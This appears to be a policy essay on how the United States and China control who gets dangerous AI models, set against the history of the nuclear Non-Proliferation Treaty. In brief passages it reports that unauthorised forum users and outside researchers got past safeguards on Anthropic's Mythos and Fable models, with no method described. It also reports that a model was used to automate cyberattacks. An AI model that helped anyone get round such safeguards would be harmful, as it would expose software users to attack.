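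The ability to recall the weapon mattered even less to these decisions. The United States keeps some control over Britain's missiles by servicing them, but neither it nor Iran kept similar control when arming a proxy. Iran is in the weaker position because nobody can buy back what Houthi engineers have learned, whereas the CIA could at least count missiles and offer money for them.

Leah offers another reason why states withhold the bomb, one that doesn't depend on the risk of getting caught. A nuclear weapon would make an armed group nearly its sponsor's equal, whereas limited conventional arms let the sponsor regulate the group's power more easily. No state has given an armed group a nuclear weapon, so the record can't show whether fear of punishment or fear of losing control matters more. The difference would matter for a very destructive weapon that was hard to trace, such as a disease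 agent, because Lieber and Press's argument gives little reason to expect states to withhold it, while Leah's still gives some.

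## American frontier AI models and allied governments

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it thought too dangerous to sell to the public. With little human help, the model could find weaknesses in software and write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic offered it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Over the following months the company and the American government disagreed about who should have access, and allied governments learned that they could lose it quickly.

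Mythos is a frontier model, meaning it is among the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic let partners use it but kept the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run Mythos without Anthropic, but partners with this kind of hosted access can use it only as long as Anthropic and the American government allow.

### Why Mythos counted as dangerous

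Attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws, and attackers most want the ones the software's maker doesn't know about. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of these unknown flaws in testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the project's first partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

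In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Mythos Preview's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. These were exercises, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that a real attack also depends heavily on the operator's skill and tools. But Anthropic says that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a weaker, commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

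### From 50 organisations to 15 countries

Anthropic's access programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partner organisations, most of them American, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike. Only the American and British governments had the model, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. Australian agencies reportedly got a briefing but no access. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that many foreign banks, regulators and governments asked for the model or for a briefing on the flaws it had found.

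On the day of the announcement, a small group from a private online forum got past Anthropic's controls and gained access to Mythos. The details are unclear, but The Next Web reported that the breach made American officials more anxious about adding users.

By the end of April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. An administration official told Bloomberg that more users meant more risk of misuse, and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own work. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was already using Mythos.

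On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, roughly twice as many as the White House had opposed. Anthropic said it had first worked closely with the government for several weeks, which suggests that officials had softened their objection. It did not name the new partners, but the Financial Times, cited by Business Standard, listed 14 countries from its own sources, along with NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA. The companies included Samsung, SK Telecom and the payments network SWIFT. Anthropic said it had picked organisations whose software many others rely on, so its criterion was the damage an attack could do, but every country on the Financial Times list was an American ally or a friendly state.

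### The letter of 12 June

A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a version for the public. Fable 5 has reduced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Donald Trump.

In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both models under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the letter required a licence for any use outside the United States and any use by a foreign person inside it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered the company's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and that no government had used export controls this way on a frontier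 model before.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The order's terms therefore did not cover Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had just promised to foreign partners, and those partners may have lost less than the public argument implied.

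Accounts of the motive differ. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. The official said Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other theories that were circulating. One was that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company a powerful version without White House permission. The other was that the administration was continuing its quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

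The jailbreak is the best-supported explanation for the order. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. But a jailbreak does not explain why the order singled out foreigners, since an American could misuse a jailbroken model just as easily. The reason was probably legal. The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, and export controls let the Commerce Department act within hours, but only against foreign access.

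On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, put their number at more than 100, including many of the largest American companies. It also said officials were concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other hostile countries could misuse such systems. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether. Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

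Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations at first, and Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government before extending it to foreign Glasswing partners. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it chooses.

### How the allies ranked and what they said

| Partner | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 when controls ended |
|---|---|---|
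| United States | Government agencies and most of the first 50 organisations, from April | Cleared for American organisations |
| Britain | The government, before the June extension | Foreign partners to wait for coordination with Washington |
| Australia, Canada, New Zealand | Included in June | As for Britain |
| Seven EU states, ENISA, NATO, Switzerland | Included in June, according to the Financial Times | As for Britain |
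| India, Japan, South Korea | Included in June, according to the Financial Times | As for Britain |
| United Arab Emirates | Not on the reported list | Nothing announced |

Britain was the first foreign government to get access. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States, had to wait with everyone else. India, which has no defence treaty with the United States, got access at the same time as Japan, which has one. The Commerce Department then intervened with a letter that made none of these distinctions and treated British users the same as Russian ones.

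Foreign governments had begun to complain before the letter. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, heard foreign diplomats complain that Glasswing had started with only American participants (Kerry 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*). The June extension pleased some of them, and Australia's signals intelligence agency publicly welcomed it.

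Two days after the letter, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the loss of Mythos and Fable could happen to anyone who relied too much on certain models. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian staff, sued the American government over the lost access. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. Earlier in June, the EU had launched its programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology, so the letter strengthened an existing policy. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model.

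Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticizes the US government as inconsistent for making Anthropic cut allied governments off from an important model after American officials had written in a memo that no AI vendor should be able to do that to the United States. The criticism is fair, but the order apparently did not mention Mythos Preview, which limits how much it can have harmed allied security.

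The EU still had no settled access to Mythos when the controls ended. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes a Commission spokesman who hoped for more talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing, a month after the Financial Times had listed ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as a participant. The Emirati government was asking for a say in the controls as well as for the models. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should help to set the rules, so that they would not be "something that gets imposed."

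### OpenAI's access schemes

The Commission did have a substitute for Mythos in GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival. OpenAI had its own system of graded access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave vetted defenders new models before the public, and a related initiative, Daybreak, brought together partners for its cyber security model. The America First Policy Institute writes that the government later based its early-access rules on such programmes. RUSI reports a complaint from security researchers that they did not always understand what kind of access OpenAI and other developers had given them.

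Europe resembled a buyer in Gheorghe's nuclear market, who can go to a second supplier when the first hesitates, except that Anthropic and OpenAI answer to the same government. Officials were soon involved in OpenAI's releases too. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It did this at the administration's request, and said that it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. In early July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

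OpenAI also released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages. In September it announced a first release to a limited set of organisations, with wider sales to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to relax those limits for users in Daybreak.

### Who decides

At first the companies drew up their own lists. On 2 June, the day Anthropic extended Glasswing, Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a formal role. The order asks developers to let officials examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before release, mainly to look for dangerous cyber abilities. A draft he had shelved in May reportedly asked for 90 days. Scientific American reported that the order also asks companies to work with the administration to "select trusted partners" for early access.

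RUSI notes that the government gets to see a model before any other partner and uses a classified threshold to decide which models to examine. The European Union also claims a right to examine models, but under a published law.

Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence for two models. HSF Kramer links this to the department's growing use of "is informed" letters, which tell one exporter that it needs a licence for a particular product. The department had sent such letters to Nvidia about its chips for China. Because the government does not have to publish a rule first, it can change a company's obligations overnight.

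In July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate who received new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). One of them said that companies would need explicit government approval for each partner. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a programme for government and industry to find and fix software flaws together, and CNBC's source said that it would also control access to models. A White House official denied this and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

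Quartz (2026) repeated the CNBC story without a new source, so the claim about partner lists rests on very few people. It is still believable because, although companies remained formally free to decide, OpenAI had just held back a launch at the government's request, two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the result works like a licensing system that Congress never authorised. The think tank leans left, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime" to Semafor.

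The administration finished its framework for these reviews in August and told a handful of companies that it would not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the large developers have read it and that a coalition from both left and right wants it made public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. The framework is known to exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that this leaves out the leading Chinese models.

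Nobody outside the briefings knows whether the framework lets companies share models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed this as unanswered in mid-October. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, so he is not neutral, but the framework's supporters could settle the matter by publishing the text.

The administration met the companies that had signed its AI accord, including Anthropic and OpenAI, on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors and setting up internal controls, and the White House statement did not mention foreign access. Even if the framework allowed foreign access, that might not protect allies for long, because the Commerce Department could stop it with another letter.

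### Chips as an instrument of alliance

The United States also ranks its partners through the export of advanced chips, which developers need to train and run frontier models. In January 2025, the Biden administration set out this ranking in the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups and put almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule also controlled where companies could store the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That month, on a visit to the Gulf, Trump promoted deals to build large data centres with American chips in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

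His administration preferred agreements with chosen partners. Its main multilateral agreement is Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things AI depends on. By July 2026, 24 governments had joined. The EU and several European governments signed in late June, while the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were still in force. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica and use American technology where possible, and to "build around what we can't."

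An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington now treats chips as something it can trade for political and economic alignment, and that Trump's approach is more aggressive and transactional than Biden's. A Chinese university is hardly neutral on American export policy, but a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 supports part of this description.

The November rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its groups of countries and its control on model weights. It replaced them with narrower licence requirements, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. They also need one for the United Arab Emirates, unless the deal involves only organisations Washington has approved in advance. The administration therefore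 kept the Gulf partnership but chose who could take part.

Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that Washington considers the first five countries likely routes for chips to reach buyers it wants to exclude. The licence requirement for these countries does not apply when the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sales every month. An American company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, which leaves more of the computing power in friendly countries under American ownership. The Commerce Department may add more countries and is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

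The rule also tries to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they cannot buy. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data centre in an allied country later takes on such customers, it must get a licence itself.

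Even close partners had little say in some of the details. Chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rule, so the factories that make their most advanced chips now need a licence to ship them, unless the government has already approved the designer by another route.

The United States has had no general published control on exporting frontier model weights since the Diffusion Rule ended. The government can still write to a company, as it did in June, and it has a framework that the public can't read. A developer that wanted to put a copy of its model on an allied government's computers could not tell from any public rule whether it was allowed to.

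### Hoarding or selective sharing

Some of this record looks like hoarding. The White House opposed giving more users access to Mythos partly to protect the government's own use of the model. The June letter made no exception for allies, not even Britain, and when officials relented they cleared American organisations first. Kerry writes that the cut-off "brands allies as adversaries". He was running the Commerce Department in 2013, and compares the cut-off to the damage that Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance did to American technology companies that year. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, likens American control of frontier models to China's hold on magnets and Iran's on the Strait of Hormuz, chokepoints that a government can open or close at will.

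But the US government is probably not set on keeping frontier models for itself, since it let Fable 5 return to users worldwide after 18 days and let Anthropic announce access for organisations in India and at NATO. White House spokesman Kush Desai said that the administration was weighing innovation against security concerns that affect "both the United States and our allies". It also had a plausible reason for caution, because the first unauthorised users had got into Mythos within a day.

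Selective sharing describes the period as a whole better than hoarding does, with two reservations. One is that Washington wants to see each model first and to be able to withdraw access, which is far easier with a hosted model than with the missiles it services for Britain. The other is that if foreign Glasswing partners are still waiting for Mythos 5, the case for hoarding is stronger. Neither Anthropic's June statement nor the White House's account of the December meeting gives a date for their access.

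The sharing has also been narrow. Partners received access to a tool for repairing their own software, and no American developer is known to have given an allied government the weights of a frontier model. This is further from selective proliferation than when the United States gave Britain warhead designs after 1958. The sharing came closer as the American government took over from the companies in deciding who had access, because in selective proliferation a state itself helps a partner.

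The value of what Washington controls may not last. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, because users can download the open ones and run them with relatively little risk. He doubted that this would worry the administration much, since no other country came close to the United States in building data centres and making chips.

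## Chinese AI and its recipients abroad

Most of China's leading AI developers publish the weights of their models and cannot take them back afterwards.

### Why Chinese firms publish their models

The best-known Chinese release is R1, which the start-up DeepSeek published in January 2025. It came close to the best American models at a much lower price. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, attributes the spread of Chinese models abroad since then to their low prices and improving capabilities.

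The companies had commercial reasons to give their models away. They were trying to catch up with American developers whom customers already knew and trusted. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that publishing the weights won them trust, recognition and users around the world, at the cost of revenue. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy would have protected his company's lead only for a while. Publishing a model also encourages other developers to build on it, and the company can still earn money by running it for customers. Z.AI, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud service.

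The companies usually don't publish the training data or the code used to prepare it, so a recipient can use and adapt the model but could not easily make another like it. In that respect, releasing an open-weight model is more like supplying a finished weapon than supplying the factory that makes it.

Publishing a model's weights is the opposite of selective proliferation, because the supplier doesn't choose the recipient. Pakistan, India, an American start-up and an armed group can all download the same files. A licence may forbid some uses, but it does little to prevent them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military use, although Meta's terms prohibited this.

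Recipients do not benefit equally. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) fills about two terabytes of memory when stored at one byte per parameter. Running it takes a server full of expensive chips, which most governments could buy but most armed groups would struggle to get and power. Smaller open models run on a laptop but can do less.

### The October proposal

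In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and others about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how far AI could speed up cyberattacks.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published *Announcement No. 48 of 2026*. It proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies that China would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

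One proposed ban covers AI that generates malicious code and changes it to escape detection, if the AI meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence, because defenders use it too. Mythos does both kinds of work, so a Chinese equivalent could fall under both the ban and the licence requirement.

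The main entry on large models covers weights, source code, architecture and training methods. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, lists three thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under the licence requirement:

- training that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

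ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth as much computation. Four models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third is vague because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and counts measures as different as safety and volume of use. But this threshold would keep the rule up to date, since a top ten would still cover the best models as AI improves, whereas a fixed number would cover more and more ordinary ones.

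The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters. So if the draft export curbs become law unchanged, their licence requirement will soon cover much of what the leading Chinese companies make.

How a model reaches foreigners would matter as much as its size. The ministry described different treatment for each route in its answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reprinted in full.

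| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| The company runs it and users connect through an app, a website or their own software | No control |
| A light version runs on the user's own device | No control |
| The weights are already public | No control |
| The company publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| The company installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
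| The company installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

Most of these rules depend on how much control the supplier gives up. A company that runs the model itself can cut a user off, so the ministry requires no licence for that, but it requires a full licence when a foreign customer gets a private copy. A company that publishes the weights, however, would get a licence almost as soon as it applied, even though it loses control over every user at once. A foreign army would therefore face more paperwork to buy a copy under contract than to download the same model after publication.

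The ministry says it wants to support open-source development, and many Chinese companies build on published models. Officials would still learn of each release through the automatic licence. ChinaTalk also expects companies to rush to release large models before the rule becomes final, because models already public would stay exempt.

Under the draft, China would control weights and leave hosted access to the companies. This is almost the reverse of American policy, which restricted foreigners' hosted access in June but has no general published control on exporting weights. But the ministry's exemption for hosted access covers models that need a licence, so it doesn't settle whether a company could offer one of the banned technologies online.

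### Registration, licences and what has happened since

Since 16 October, without waiting for the comment period, the ministries have required companies to register before exporting any of the 40 listed technologies, even if the export was already under way. The duty applies to selling the technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad, and letting control of it pass to a foreign owner. Companies must report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. The ministry told exporters to judge for themselves whether the duty covers them, according to ITHome's text of its answers.

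ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a system, and thinks Beijing wants the data before deciding what to license. The rule on foreign owners follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review.

The announcement does not specify who would grant licences for AI models. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the catalogue does not describe the review process, which other regulations cover. Under rules from 2009, a company applies to its province's commerce department, which reviews the trade side while the provincial science department reviews the technology. When China added certain algorithms to the catalogue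 in 2020, during the first Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok, the app's owner, ByteDance, applied to the Beijing city commerce bureau. Few people thought the bureau would decide that case alone, and local officials would probably not decide alone on a leading AI model either.

Comments on the proposed changes closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a South Korean law firm's note dated 1 December, describes the final scope as undecided. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Registration is therefore the only part of the announcement in force. A separate Chinese control on drone-related goods, which took effect on 18 November, may matter more to armed groups in the short run because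 the Houthis build their drones partly from Chinese parts.

### Easier terms for partners

The ministry's spokesperson justified the AI controls partly by the danger that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might obtain the technology, according to The Straits Times. In the same statement, the spokesperson said China will give "more convenience and support" to exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making, according to Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency.

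China led the creation of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The entertainment site Supercar Blondie published the full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The signatories include Pakistan, Russia, Belarus, Myanmar, Cuba and Venezuela, but not Iran or North Korea. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which are hardly Chinese clients, also signed.

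This promise is the closest published Chinese AI policy comes to selective proliferation, because it combines a control aimed at non-state actors with an easier route for chosen governments. It is still a weak example, because the ministry has not explained the easier terms and did not say that they would extend to the technologies it wants to ban.

Beijing presents the organisation as a service to poorer countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called it China's response to the Global South, and describes AI as an "international public good". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the opening and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology. Beijing's account is partly supported by the publication of model weights, which lets a university in Zambia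 use a leading Chinese model without asking permission.

### What China has supplied to its partners

China is not publicly known to have transferred a restricted frontier model to a partner government or armed group. Until October 2026 it had no general restriction on exporting frontier models, and a partner that wanted a good one could usually download it. The registration system may now record private transfers, but the ministry has not promised to publish the entries.

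The better-documented transfers involve satellites, surveillance equipment and conventional arms, and some of them use little AI or none.

| Recipient | What it received | Supplier | Did the Chinese state direct it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Fighter aircraft, missiles and satellite launches | State companies | Yes | Strong, since both governments announce much of it |
| Pakistan | Live intelligence on Indian forces in May 2025 | The Chinese government, according to India | Yes, if it happened | Weak, an Indian general's claim |
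| Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Myanmar | Systems to filter and monitor the internet | Geedge Networks | Not shown | Strong, from leaked company files |
| Russia's Wagner Group | Radar satellite images of Ukraine | Spacety | Not shown | Moderate, from American sanctions findings |
| Iran | Surveillance cameras and software | Tiandy | Not shown | Fairly strong, from trade research and an American trade blacklisting |
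| The Houthis | Satellite images to help them attack ships | Chang Guang Satellite | Washington alleges support for the firm, not direction | Moderate at best, an official accusation without published proof |

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that American officials believed Chang Guang Satellite Technology was supplying images that helped the Houthis target American warships and merchant ships in the Red Sea. The State Department then said publicly that the company was directly supporting Houthi attacks on American interests, and that Beijing had continued to support the company after private American complaints.

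Chang Guang runs the Jilin-1 satellites, which photograph the earth for commercial customers. The Jilin provincial government and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped found the company. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the situation and that China had worked to calm tensions in the Red Sea. The company called the accusation a fabrication and denied doing business with Iran or the Houthis.

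Washington published no images, contracts or payments that would let outsiders check its claim. Even if the claim is right, a middleman could have bought the images. The US Treasury said the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, got images this way. It sanctioned Spacety in January 2023, saying the company had supplied radar images of Ukraine to a Russian technology firm for Wagner's use. Radar works through cloud and darkness, which makes such images useful in a war.

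India made the most serious claim about direct help from the Chinese state. In July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of the Indian army, said China had given Pakistan live information about Indian positions during their four-day conflict that May. He based this on what Pakistani officers seemed to know during talks between the two armies. Pakistan's army chief rejected the claim, and China's foreign ministry said its cooperation with Pakistan was not aimed at any third party. Singh had a reason to blame a stronger power for Indian losses. But sharing intelligence would fit China's relationship with Pakistan, since China is its main arms supplier and once supplied it with uranium for a bomb.

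The evidence about Geedge is much firmer. In 2025 journalists and human rights groups analysed more than 100,000 leaked documents from the company, which has links to Fang Binxing, an engineer often called the father of China's internet filter. The documents show that Geedge sold filtering and monitoring systems to governments abroad, and Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar all appear in them as customers. These four countries later became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The sales therefore went to governments that Beijing was courting, though nobody has shown that Beijing ordered them.

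Tiandy, a Chinese camera maker, sold equipment to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, police and army, according to 2021 research by the surveillance trade publication IPVM. The United States put the company on its trade blacklist in 2022. Tiandy's software analyses faces, which makes this the clearest case of AI among the transfers, though the software is far less advanced than a frontier model.

### Dependence and deniability

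Some critics of Beijing's account say that China wants other countries to depend on it. ChinaTalk describes the export catalogue as a "toolbox of weaponizable dependencies", because recent additions, such as rare-earth processing and battery materials, cover industries that China dominates. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors made a separate criticism, telling The Straits Times that the October proposal was "more than routine maintenance". *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who call the proposal routine maintenance and say that companies could still export restricted technologies lawfully.

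The charge that Chinese AI makes its recipients dependent is fair for hosted access, cloud servers and surveillance systems, which need Chinese maintenance, updates or permission. It is much weaker for published weights, because if Beijing stopped all new releases, foreign users could keep running the models they already had, although those models would fall behind. A government that wanted leverage over its partners would publish less and host more, and the October proposal would allow companies to do that.

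The other charge is deniable arming, in which China lets companies supply partners and armed groups so that it can disclaim responsibility. The table gives this some support, since in four of the six cases the supplier is a company and the state's role is unproven. But the same pattern would appear if Beijing failed to police exporters who wanted the money, as it may have done when a state company sold Pakistan ring magnets in 1995. Under the new registration system, Beijing can no longer plausibly claim ignorance of an AI export once a company has told the ministry who will receive the listed technology and why.

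## What rival powers agree to forbid, and what they leave out

Washington and Moscow argued from 1965 to 1967 over the two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, but they disagreed about what the United States could still do with its NATO allies, above all West Germany.

### A nuclear fleet for NATO

The Multilateral Force, the mixed-crew fleet that British governments worked to block, was to have 25 ships carrying 200 American Polaris missiles, which several NATO countries would own jointly. American officials hoped a share in the fleet would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, but Soviet officials thought it would bring West Germany closer to having one.

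The American draft treaty of 17 August 1965 left room for the jointly run fleet. It forbade nuclear states to transfer weapons "into the national control of any non-nuclear State", directly or through an alliance, but no single nation would have controlled the fleet. It also forbade any step that would increase the number of states or organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". The fleet would not have increased that number as long as the United States could veto a launch.

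The Soviet draft of 24 September would have banned much more. It barred nuclear states from giving other states, or groups of states, any right to take part in owning, controlling or using nuclear weapons, and from handing control of them to another country's soldiers, even under an alliance's command. This would have ended the fleet and probably much of what NATO already did. By the late 1960s the United States kept about 7,000 nuclear warheads in Western Europe. Allied crews trained to deliver some of them, but American soldiers held the warheads and would release them only on the president's order.

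In November 1965 the UN General Assembly called in Resolution 2028 for a treaty "void of any loop-holes". The American draft had one, because it left room for a proposed NATO nuclear fleet. President Johnson had told his officials in December 1964 to stop pressing the allies to join the fleet, but Washington was unwilling to give it up while West Germany still wanted a share. In March 1966 the United States amended its draft to define control as the ability to fire nuclear weapons "without the concurrent decision of an existing nuclear-weapon State". Moscow rejected the amendment because it would still have allowed the fleet as long as the United States had a veto over firing.

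Support for the fleet kept shrinking. In May 1966 the Senate voted 84 to 0 for a resolution backing efforts to reach a treaty. In September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, began to move towards a text that would list only what states could not do. A new West German government that no longer insisted on joint ownership took office in December, and by the end of the year the American and Soviet negotiators had worked out most of Article I.

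The ban on transfer to "any recipient whatsoever" covered alliances as well as states, so the United States had to give up the fleet, which had few supporters left. In return, the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a ban on allies taking part in the use of nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore does not mention American bombs on allied soil, allied crews who train with them, or NATO's joint nuclear planning, and the United States kept these arrangements, which its allies relied on.

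In April 1967 Washington gave its allies a set of answers about the treaty, which Alberque reprints. Besides claiming the right to keep weapons on allied soil, Washington said that if NATO decided to go to war, "the treaty would no longer be controlling", and the ban on handing over warheads would lapse. It also said that a future federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members. Soviet officials did not contradict the answers in public. The Johnson administration gave them to the Senate in July 1968, after the treaty had opened for signature.

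On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Geneva, with the article on inspections still blank. This was the first official joint text most other countries had seen, although the superpowers had settled its central ban months earlier. Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the West German chancellor, had complained in February of "atomic complicity" between them.

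### Collusion between rivals

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman similarly argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the treaty rested on collusion between the superpowers, which both wanted to limit the bomb's spread and each restrained its own side. The treaty is usually described instead as a bargain in which states without the bomb agreed not to acquire it in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament.

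Neither superpower could easily have done this alone. A superpower has its own reasons to keep allies from getting the bomb, as Kroenig argued, but refusing them is much harder if its rival is arming its own allies, and an ally it refuses may look for another protector.

For such a deal to hold, each side needs enough influence over its partners to stop them, through protection it can withdraw or supplies it can cut off. Each also needs a way to check that the other is complying, which inspections partly provided. The two sides must also agree on what counts as forbidden help, and two years of argument over NATO's fleet settled that well enough for both governments to sign.

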